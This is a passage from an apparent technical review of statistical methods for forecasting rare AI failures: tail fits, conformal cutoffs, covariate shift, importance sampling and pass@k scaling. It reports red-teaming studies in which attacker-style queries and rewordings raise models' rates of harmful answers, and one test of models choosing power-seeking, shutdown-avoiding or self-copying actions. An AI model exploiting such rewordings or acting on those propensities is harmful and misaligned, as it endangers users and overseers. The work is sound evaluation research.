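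Hosking and Wallis devised the standard test of homogeneity in 1993. It uses L-moments, which summarize a distribution through weighted averages of the ordered data and are less sensitive to extreme values than variance and skewness. The analyst measures how much the L-moments differ between sites, then simulates regions in which all sites share one distribution. The statistic H₁ is the observed spread minus the average simulated spread, divided by the standard deviation of the simulated spreads. A region with H₁ below 1 counts as acceptably homogeneous. *Fast and direct nonparametric procedures* objects that the simulation relies on a subjective choice of distribution, the four-parameter Kappa, and that the analyst must fit it before knowing whether the sites share a distribution.

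Short records cause a worse problem because they give the test little power. Suppose a similar statistic is calculated for the tail shapes of ten datasets with 50 exceedances each. If the true shapes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimates vary only about 23% more than they would from sampling error alone. The statistic then averages close to 1, and the group passes about half the time. Yet for a target whose shape is 0.1 when the group mean is 0, the regional curve puts the one-in-100,000 level at 8.5 scale units instead of the true 13.4.

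### Negative transfer

Borrowing data can make an estimate worse than using the target's own data alone, which statisticians call negative transfer. One cause is a difference between the true values in the two populations, but Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Quantile Regression with Distribution Shift* that it can happen even when the quantile is the same in both.

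The precision of an estimated quantile depends on how densely the data lie around it. Let the target have *n*₀ observations with density *f*₀ at the quantile, and the source *n*₁ observations with density *f*₁. In the simplest case, the variance of the target-only estimate is proportional to 1/(*n*₀*f*₀²), and that of the pooled estimate to (*n*₀ + *n*₁)/(*n*₀*f*₀ + *n*₁*f*₁)². With 100 target observations and 900 source observations, pooling increases the variance if the source density is below about 24% of the target density. In simulations at the 20th percentile, Bai and colleagues found clear negative transfer from three kinds of noisier source, even though the source and target had the same regression coefficients.

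The harm in this example comes from counting each observation equally, as the index flood method also does. A weighted average that accounted for the two densities would do no worse than the target alone, but the analyst would have to estimate those densities from the few observations in the far tail. Bai and colleagues instead screen out sources that have too little information near the quantile or whose coefficients differ too much from the target's.

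Huang, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Estimation and inference for transfer learning with high-dimensional quantile regression*, compare sources with the target using only their coefficients. They accept a source if its coefficients differ from the target's by no more than *h* in total. A large *h* admits misleading sources, while a small one excludes useful ones. Because the coefficients depend on the quantile, a source may qualify at one level and not at another. An exam that is a good proxy for the median expert may be a poor one for the top 1%, where the developer has the least data to check it.

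### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

Sometimes the proxy covers the same cases as the target, only less accurately. An automated grader can score 100,000 answers cheaply, for example, while experts can check 1,000. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a way to combine the two without assuming that the grader is accurate. For the share of answers above some level of danger, the estimate is

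grader's share in the large set + (experts' share − grader's share) in the checked set.

The bracketed term corrects for the grader's bias. To estimate a quantile, the analyst adjusts the level until the corrected share reaches the desired value. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applies the same correction when the analyst has to train the predictor on the checked cases, rotating which of them are used for training.

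*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that, when estimating an average, predictions reduce the number of true labels needed by a fraction of about *R*², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. The rule becomes less accurate with fewer than 20 labelled cases, so it would be unreliable for a panel of twelve experts.

*R*² can fall sharply when dangerous answers are rare, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the grader catches every dangerous answer and also wrongly flags one answer in 1,000. If 10% of answers are dangerous, *R*² is about 99%, and the grader replaces almost all the expert labels. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, false flags outnumber true ones by 100 to one, *R*² is about 1%, and the grader saves almost no expert labels. The 1,000 checked answers would contain about one false flag, give or take one, so the uncertainty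 in the correction would be about 100 times the rate the developer wants to measure.

Dangerous answers that the grader misses are harder to correct for. If dangerous answers occur at that rate and the grader misses half of them, the checked set has only a 0.5% chance of containing a miss. The correction will then almost certainly be zero or come from false flags alone. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 1,000 checked answers only gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on their rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes a version with guaranteed coverage for any sample size, but its intervals are wide in the tail.

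Other work makes the method safer without solving this problem. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) adds an adjustable weight on the proxy, and at zero weight the estimate uses only the true labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using predictions only where they help can beat using them everywhere. Both approaches need true labels to learn where the proxy is useful. The original method also assumes that the checked cases come from the same population as the rest, a limitation that *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) acknowledges in its own theory. If experts mostly check answers that look suspicious, the analyst has to correct for that selection.

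Deliberately checking suspicious answers can be efficient if the analyst corrects for how they were selected. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), an engineering study of soil slopes, shows how much cases from the dangerous region can change an estimate. A fast proxy for a slow simulation, fitted to 1,000 randomly drawn soils, gave a 1.6 in 1,000 chance of collapse. Adding 300 soils chosen from around the point of failure lowered the estimate to 0.67 in 1,000. The proxy had overestimated the risk, but nothing in the first 1,000 cases indicated the direction of the error.

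### Reweighting cases when the inputs change

So far the target has been one fixed population. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the model's behaviour on each input does not. Statisticians correct for it by weighting each old case by the likelihood ratio, which is how common its kind of input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 evaluation queries are in Swahili and 50% of deployment queries will be. Each Swahili query gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each non-Swahili query gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If the model gives a dangerous answer to 2 of the 50 Swahili queries and 4 of the 950 others, the raw rate is 0.6% and the reweighted rate is 2.2%, most of which comes from the two Swahili answers.

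The effective sample size expresses this loss of information. A common approximation is

*n*_eff = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights).

In the example it is about 190, so the 1,000 queries provide about as much information as 190 drawn from the deployment mix. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this reduction makes the error rates of reweighted methods more variable.

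The effective sample size can be large even when the source data has a gap in the tail. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. For the weights to average 1, the region must hold roughly one in 2,000 source cases and one in 100 target cases. The effective sample size falls by less than a quarter, yet a source sample of 1,000 would probably contain no case from the region. If the dangerous inputs lie there, the effective sample size alone will badly mislead an analyst. Bounds that depend on the largest weight are more cautious because they treat the whole sample as 21 times smaller.

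In practice, the analyst must estimate the likelihood ratio from unlabelled inputs. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports that, surprisingly, an estimated ratio can give a less variable result than the true one. With a new model, however, the same query may have a different elicitation probability, and no weighting of old results by input can correct for that.

### Conformal cutoffs

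Conformal prediction gives a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. If the analyst scores *n* calibration cases and sets the cutoff at the highest score, a new case from the same population has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it, because each of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely to score highest. With this cutoff, an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration cases, and a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999.

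The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. For any one set of 999 cases, the true share of cases above the highest score has about a 37% chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000. A developer who wants 95% confidence that their own cutoff meets the target needs about 3,000 calibration cases, by the rule of three.

With fewer than 999 cases, the method has to extrapolate. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that ordinary conformal prediction then loses its guarantee, and describes a remedy that fits a generalized Pareto tail to the calibration scores. This remedy, proposed in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), achieves the stated error rate only in the limit of large samples and under assumptions about the tail. The analyst again has to choose a fit threshold and estimate ξ from a few exceedances.

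*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extended the method to changed inputs by weighting each calibration score by its likelihood ratio. The method also weights the new case and treats its unknown score as infinitely high. If the new case has more than 1 in 1,000 of the total weight, no finite cutoff has the required error rate. In the Swahili example, a new Swahili query has a weight of 10, and the calibration set has a total weight of about 1,000, so the query's share is roughly 1%. The developer would need about 9,990 calibration queries to get any usable cutoff for Swahili at the 1 in 1,000 level, compared with about 530 for other queries.

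### Inputs that the source never had

Weighting cannot help with a kind of input that is missing from the source data, because there is no old case to weight and the likelihood ratio has zero in its denominator. The coverage theorem for weighted conformal prediction therefore requires that any input possible in the new population was also possible in the old one, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly. If a developer calibrates on single questions and users then run long sessions with tools, the theorem does not guarantee coverage for those sessions.

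Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, describe the extreme case where source and target inputs have no overlap. The error of a prediction based only on source data then never falls below some constant, however much source data there is.

They also study an intermediate case, in which every target input is possible in the source but extreme inputs are much more common in the target. Earlier measures of similarity become infinite here, so the older theory could not show that source data help. Zamolodtchikov and Hang replace them with an exponent γ that compares how fast the two tails fall. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with exponential distributions, and target inputs are on average twice as large as source inputs, so γ can be anything below 1/2. For a smooth relationship between input and outcome, and ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the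 guaranteed squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data when there is no shift. With the shift, a standard method that averages the outcomes of the nearest source cases needs just over 1,000 times as much. Their version, which averages fewer cases where source data are sparse, needs a little over 100 times as much. The source data help, but slowly, and only because the relationship is smooth and is the same in source and target.

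### Close overall, far apart in the tail

A developer cannot guarantee that a cutoff transfers at every deployment size just by showing that the old and new populations are close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and 1-Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for any positive limits on these two measures and any gap *D*, there are two distributions within the limits whose one-in-*N* levels differ by at least *D* when *N* is large enough.

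In the proof's construction, source scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the one-in-*N* level is log *N*. The deployment distribution is the same except that a fraction 2/*N* of its cases come from a copy shifted upwards by log *N* + *D*. At least 2 in *N* deployment cases then score above log *N* + *D*, so the one-in-*N* level is at least that high. For *N* = 100,000 and *D* = 3, the source level is 11.5 and the deployment level is at least 14.5. Yet by the proof's bounds, the KL divergence is at most about 0.0001 and the Wasserstein distance at most about 0.0003, because both measures are averages and only 2 cases in 100,000 differ. A sample of 1,000 deployment queries would have a 2% chance of containing a shifted case. On the elicitation score ψ, a gap of 3 could separate a query that works 37% of the time from one that works 95% of the time.

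Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the result does not rule out a very conservative forecast or show that every method fails at a fixed deployment size. They also give a condition under which a forecast carries over. If the share of deployment cases above each high level is at most ρ times the source share, the developer can forecast for ρ*N* queries instead of *N*. In the earlier Gumbel-tail example, setting ρ = 10 would mean replacing the 37% forecast for 100,000 queries with the 55% forecast for a million. In the pair from the proof, ρ would have to be about 41. Even then the adjustment is modest, but to justify a value of ρ the developer must know something about deployment cases beyond the highest score in either sample.

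### Certifying a capability from a finite test

The results so far concern one cutoff and one new population, but a capability claim usually covers a whole family of tasks, most of which nobody will ever test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a finite test can support such a claim if the evaluator can only query the model as a black box.

The analysis begins with average performance in each of *m* environments, such as *m* branches of laboratory work. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to *m*/ε², where ε is the permitted error, because success in one branch tells the evaluator nothing about another. Looking only for the model's worst branch doesn't generally take fewer queries, since the evaluator doesn't know in advance which one it is.

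Overlap between environments changes the result. The evaluator can then draw tasks from one common mixture and reweight the results for each environment by likelihood ratios. The required number of queries is at most of the order of

(1 + *V*) log(*m*/δ)/ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and *V* measures how far the least well covered environment lies from the best common mixture. The measure is the χ² divergence, and 1 + χ² is the factor by which reweighting shrinks the effective sample size, about 5.3 in the Swahili example. With 1,000 environments, *V* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor multiplying 1/ε² is about 20 instead of 1,000, leaving aside constants. Wu and colleagues show that the cost must grow with *V* for a broad class of methods, but not yet for all.

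This is encouraging for cutoffs on average scores, but it does not extend to tail quantiles, because two distributions can have a small χ² divergence and still differ greatly in the tail. In Schwarzer and Niekum's pair of distributions, the χ² divergence is about 4e^*D*/*N*, or 0.0008 for the figures above. A test could certify the average almost perfectly in both populations and miss the entire gap in the tail.

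Wu and colleagues obtain an impossibility result for claims that allow no exceptions. They consider models that give a right or wrong answer to every string of *n* bits, and an evaluator who wants to estimate the number of wrong answers to within *M*. The model is either always right or wrong on a run of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. Unless the evaluator makes about 2^(*n*−2)/(2*M* + 1) queries, the test will probably miss the run and the two models will look identical. For 40-bit inputs and *M* = 1,000, the evaluator needs more than 137 million queries to tell a perfect model from one with 2,001 failures. Assuming that the model is small doesn't help, because a simple circuit can implement the faulty one. Random testing would still show that failures are rare, since 2,001 errors among about a trillion inputs is a rate of about 2 in a billion.

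The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability often has this form, because a single prompt that reliably draws the capability out refutes it. A finite test can certify a low average success rate, but it can't certify that no such prompt exists unless the evaluator knows something about how the model's answers to different prompts are related. Wu and colleagues give an example in which such knowledge is sufficient. If a model is known to compute the parity of some subset of the input bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), then any wrong choice of subset gives wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would expose the error with more than 99.999% probability. No comparable rule is known for a large language model's answers.

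Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows the full family of tasks in advance, and leave the case of partial knowledge to future work. A developer testing whether a model can help with biological weapons knows some of the steps where novices fail, but has no complete list of the tasks an attacker might bring to the model.

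## Controlled experiments: forecasts checked against larger samples of the same kind

An analyst can check a tail forecast by collecting a large set of queries, hiding most of them, and predicting the hidden part from the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so they differ only in size and random variation. Jones and colleagues tested their Gumbel-tail line this way. Later teams used related designs to measure rare outputs and to predict success over many attempts at a task.

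### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues picked ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a specific fact about the substance. The researchers dropped queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since an attacker would not yet know it. They calculated each remaining query's elicitation probability on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

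In most of these experiments, the target behaviour was producing one fixed sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence quickly, without sampling. But a model can state the same fact in other words, so the calculated probability is usually far below the real chance of a harmful answer.

The experiments forecast three quantities:

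- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* deployment queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when someone asks each of the *n* queries once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

These measures can differ widely for the same model. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.001% and no query exceeds the 50% level, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A developer worried about a jailbreak that attackers could share and reuse would look at worst-query risk. Aggregate risk matters more if a single harmful answer would be catastrophic.

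### How close the forecasts came

For worst-query risk, the evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. The researchers compared the line through the ten highest scores with their log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average absolute errors in log units, where an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

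| Measure | Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 log units is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Yet Jones and colleagues found that the Gumbel-tail forecast fell within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within one order of magnitude was 86%.

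Most of these errors involve tiny probabilities. The average absolute error in worst-query risk was below 0.02 for both methods, because even the best query seldom made the exact sentence likely. A forecast of one in a million when the truth is one in 10,000 is off by two log units. That error would matter for aggregate risk, where small probabilities add up over many queries, but not to a developer who only wants to know whether some query works reliably.

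Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 log units, but cut the log-normal baseline's by only 0.08. The baseline improved little because its error came from assuming the wrong distribution shape, which more data doesn't fix.

The size of the deployment set made less difference. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the error was 1.29 log units for 10,000 deployment queries and 1.21 for 90,000. However, a pool of 100,000 queries can supply about nine separate tests with 10,000 deployment queries but only one with 90,000, so the 1.21 figure comes from at most 76 forecasts (19 substances on four models). That is too few to conclude that extrapolating further doesn't affect the error.

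The Gumbel-tail line under-predicted worst-query risk 34% of the time. The log-normal method did so 72% of the time, and its under-predictions tended to be larger. The 34% rate is consistent with Schwarzer and Niekum's calculation that a line through the top ten scores overshoots on average, even when the tail is perfectly straight. But a method that under-predicts risk about a third of the time needs a safety margin, and this one gives no uncertainty estimate from which to set it. Jones and colleagues list adding such estimates as future work.

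The gap between the methods was widest for behaviour frequency. Here the researchers used only the probability of the key word, given that the model had already produced the start of the sentence. They made a forecast only when fewer than one in *m* queries exceeded the chosen level, where *m* is the size of the evaluation set. The log-normal error of 4.04 corresponds to a factor of about 11,000. A modest mistake about the scores can produce an error this large, because in a straight tail the share of queries falls exponentially as the score rises. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved their error, but a developer has only one evaluation set and so faces the error of a single forecast.

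For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues used deployment sets of up to 500,000 queries, drawn with replacement from the same 100,000. The largest sets therefore contained no new queries, which they note slightly understates the true risk. The tests show that the method can add up small probabilities over many uses, but they provide little evidence about queries rarer than one in 100,000.

### Sampled answers and ordinary system prompts

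A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with real answers. They sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. They kept only the substances for which no query in a first batch of 100 had produced the key word half the time. The evaluation sets again had up to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets up to 10,000.

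The average absolute log error in worst-query risk was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Either figure is much smaller than before, partly because the probabilities were much larger. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave a larger error, 0.29.

The forecast is most useful to a developer when no evaluation query works half the time but some deployment query does. It gave a value above 50% in 75% of these cases, but choosing an alert threshold would also require the false-alarm rate. With 100 answers per query, the highest observed share is partly due to sampling noise, which inflates both the forecast and the maximum used to judge it.

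Another experiment varied the system prompt instead of using attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions on seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and measured how likely it was to pick the misaligned action under each prompt. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05 with the Gumbel-tail line and 0.12 with the log-normal method. In the harder cases, where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

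The forecasts were somewhat useful for directing a search in which a tester with a fixed budget had to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

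All these results concern propensity, and a high elicitation probability does not show that the output would enable someone to do harm.

### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

Tail forecasts need an elicitation probability for every evaluation query, and estimating these by sampling takes a lot of compute. With 10,000 answers per query, 1,000 queries require ten million answers. Wu and Hilton studied a simpler version of the problem in 2024. They estimated how often a model's most likely next token (a word or part of one) would be a given target when inputs came from a formally specified distribution. Importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events, did best in their tests.

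Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to whole answers. They first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B below about 1,000 samples per request, but less safe above that.

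An automated judge classified answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause about 63% of requests to be counted as having produced a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

Importance sampling draws answers from a modified model that is more prone to the behaviour, then weights each harmful answer by a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all samples estimates the original model's elicitation probability. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the modified model are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful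 answers about 95% of the time.

Importance sampling estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times as many samples. The reduction in samples was greatest where the behaviour was rarest. Importance sampling also matched or beat direct sampling on two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts, though the test used only 20 questions for each.

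Direct estimates are a weak check when harmful answers are rare. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples contains no harmful answer 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded queries with a direct estimate of zero, so for the remaining queries at that rate, the direct estimate is on average 58% too high. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm them.

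Importance sampling is correct on average, but it can be too low in most individual runs. This happens if the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the modified model almost never gives. Those answers would carry very large importance weights but rarely appear in a sample of 500. If they made up half the true risk, a typical estimate would be half the true value. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

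Pernice and Aranguri, in the undated post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, claim a larger reduction in sampling. They blend the model with a less safe variant in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. The log of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share rises, at least where compliance is below 50%. They call this relationship empirical and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

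They tested it on one model, Qwen 3 4B, with prompts from a public set of 200 harmful requests. Among the prompts that produced no compliance in 100 answers, each method had to distinguish those that produced some in 100,000 answers from those that produced none. The new method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling. The test doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate, because a method that put every rate ten times too low would sort the prompts equally well. The importance sampling in the comparison drew directly from the modified model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to reduce its error. The figures of 30 times and 10 to 20 times come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

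### Small changes of wording

Estimates that took less computation let Angell and colleagues compare many wordings of the same request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 of the requests, without asking it to bypass safeguards. The rewrites generally kept the meaning but often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

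Some of this contrast comes from selection, because the highest of 25 estimates will usually exceed a single one even if wording has only random effects. But direct sampling showed that the worst rewrites were in fact worse. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers each to the original and its worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B.

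An elicitation probability therefore applies to one wording of a request, not to the request in general. If an evaluation set contains one wording of each request but users write many, deployment brings variation in wording that the evaluation never sampled, as well as more queries. A tail fitted to the single wordings may not describe that variation.

Angell and colleagues used the reworded requests to test a forecast as well. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 queries in an evaluation set and the other 70% in a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

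1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts agreed well with the results in the deployment set at various levels of τ, but the test was easy. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The formula uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so for any τ above the highest evaluation estimate, F is 1 and the forecast chance of exceeding τ is zero, however many queries follow. Yet in a random 30/70 split, the riskiest query has a 70% chance of landing in the deployment set.

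Almost every request in the deployment set had also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording, since the chance that none of a given request's 25 rewrites was in the evaluation set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. The result therefore provides little evidence about requests on new subjects.

### Success over many attempts

The same problem of scale arises for capabilities when a model may try a task many times. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the average share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt, and attempts are independent, then

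pass@*k* = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the tasks.

The share of tasks solved after many attempts depends on how *p* varies between tasks as well as on its average. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts overall. If every task has *p* = 0.01, the model will almost certainly solve any given task within 1,000 attempts, but if it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, it will still solve only 1% of tasks. The table adds two cases in between, in which *p* varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β.

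| How success rates vary between tasks | One attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | over 99.99% |
| Beta, α = 1 and β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 91% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 37% |
| One in 100 always solved, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An evaluator who makes one attempt per task can't tell these cases apart, however many tasks there are, because the model succeeds on 1% of tasks in every case. A second attempt at each task separates the top row, where the model succeeds twice on one task in 10,000, from the bottom row, where it does so on one in 100. The first two rows remain hard to distinguish even after ten attempts per task.

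*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, the share still unsolved after *k* attempts falls in proportion to *k*^(−α) for large *k*. Ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved if α = 1, but 79% as many if α = 0.1, because many tasks then have success rates very close to zero.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate α and β directly from the number of successes on each task, a method called beta-binomial fitting. They also give the hardest tasks more attempts, since success at large *k* depends mostly on those. They checked their predictions against public records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, which covered mathematics, programming and harmful requests. The mathematics and programming tasks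 measure capability, and the harmful requests measure propensity.

Their predictions came closest to the truth across these datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth that of older methods. One common approach fits a straight line to pass@*k* on log scales, and it often predicted success rates above 100%. One problem is that the pass@*k* values at different *k* come from the same attempts, so they are not independent data points. Another older method sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution. It consistently under-predicted success at large *k*, which would understate the risk from a dangerous capability.

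In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts in total, the beta-binomial method predicted success over 1,000 attempts with a root-mean-square error of about 0.4 percentage points when each task got four attempts, and 0.2 when the hardest tasks got more. The binned method was off by about 17 points with equal attempts. But the simulation drew the true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and a uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial method's assumption about their shape was guaranteed to be correct.

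Kazdan and colleagues also simulated a set of tasks in which half had a 30% chance of success per attempt and half were impossible, so the true pass@*k* levels off at 50%. When every task got the same number of attempts, the fit treated some impossible tasks as merely hard and overestimated pass@*k*. Giving the unsolved tasks more attempts quickly reduced the error. The researchers point out that even with unlimited data, the method finds only the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not give the true pass@*k*.

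### How much a few attempts leave open

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, worked out what can be known without assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution or any other family. If an evaluator makes *n* attempts at each task, and *p* is a task's success rate, the counts of successes reveal the averages of *p*, *p*², up to *p*ⁿ, and nothing else about how success rates vary. The probability of failing all *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which involves powers up to *p*ᵏ. When *k* is larger than *n*, the data usually only set limits on the averages of the higher powers. Testing more tasks makes the known averages more precise, but learning the higher ones requires more attempts per task.

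They calculated the limits for four cases from the same public records, released by Brown and colleagues in 2024. The table restates their results as success over 1,000 attempts. The ranges assume the evaluator has tested enough tasks to eliminate sampling noise.

| Tasks and model | Success from 10,000 attempts per task | Range left open by 16 attempts | Range left open by 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
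| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

Singh and Singh state the uncertainty as a ratio of failure rates. After 16 attempts, the possible failure rates for the larger model span a factor of over 2,600 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 1.5 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. If the cutoff were 40% success in 1,000 attempts, however, 16 attempts per task would not settle whether the model exceeds it on CodeContests, whereas every value in the MATH ranges is far above 40%.

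With 64 attempts, the ranges in these four cases become very narrow. This is not always true, since a uniform spread of success rates still leaves a range of about 22% in the failure rate. Real evaluations also have sampling noise. For a test the size of the CodeContests one, a deliberately cautious 95% interval based only on the share of tasks with no success in 16 attempts would typically run from about 10% success to almost 100%.

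The same records also provide a separate test of beta-binomial fitting, though with the same number of attempts on every task rather than the adaptive scheme that Kazdan and colleagues recommend. Using 64 attempts per task, the fit under-predicted success over 1,000 attempts by about 1 to 4 percentage points on MATH and CodeContests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted 99.999% when the true figure was about 99.8%, underestimating the failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

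The GSM8K result is due to a single problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the other 126 more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to those easy problems assigns almost no probability to one this hard. An error of 0.2 points hardly matters for a cutoff on average success, but it would matter a great deal if the hard problem were the step that kept an attacker from finishing.

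### What a random split can test

Random splits test the effect of scale alone. Because the evaluation and deployment sets come from one pool, a failed forecast must be due to chance or to the wrong tail shape, not to a change in users. The repeated-attempt studies have the same advantage because they hold the task, the prompt and the scoring fixed. Singh and Singh stress that changing any of these changes the success rate being measured.

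The size of the pool limits how large a forecast such a test can check. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, because obtaining the true answer for a billion queries would be too expensive. They expect their method to extend to such numbers because each factor of ten adds only a short step on a log scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six such steps, twice the longest distance they tested, and their data don't show whether the tail stays straight that far.

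A random split also cannot show what happens when the source of queries changes. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study distribution shift and that real attackers may adapt to the model. In their repeated-attempt forecasts, Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, which excludes an attacker who learns from each failure.

Splitting the pool by group would make the test harder. For example, the 309 reworded requests could be divided so that all 25 versions of a request stay together, with about 93 requests used to forecast the other 216. The forecast would then have to cover subjects missing from the evaluation set, though still only the kinds of request that one benchmark's writers thought of.

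## Controlled experiments: unstable tail fits and changed inputs

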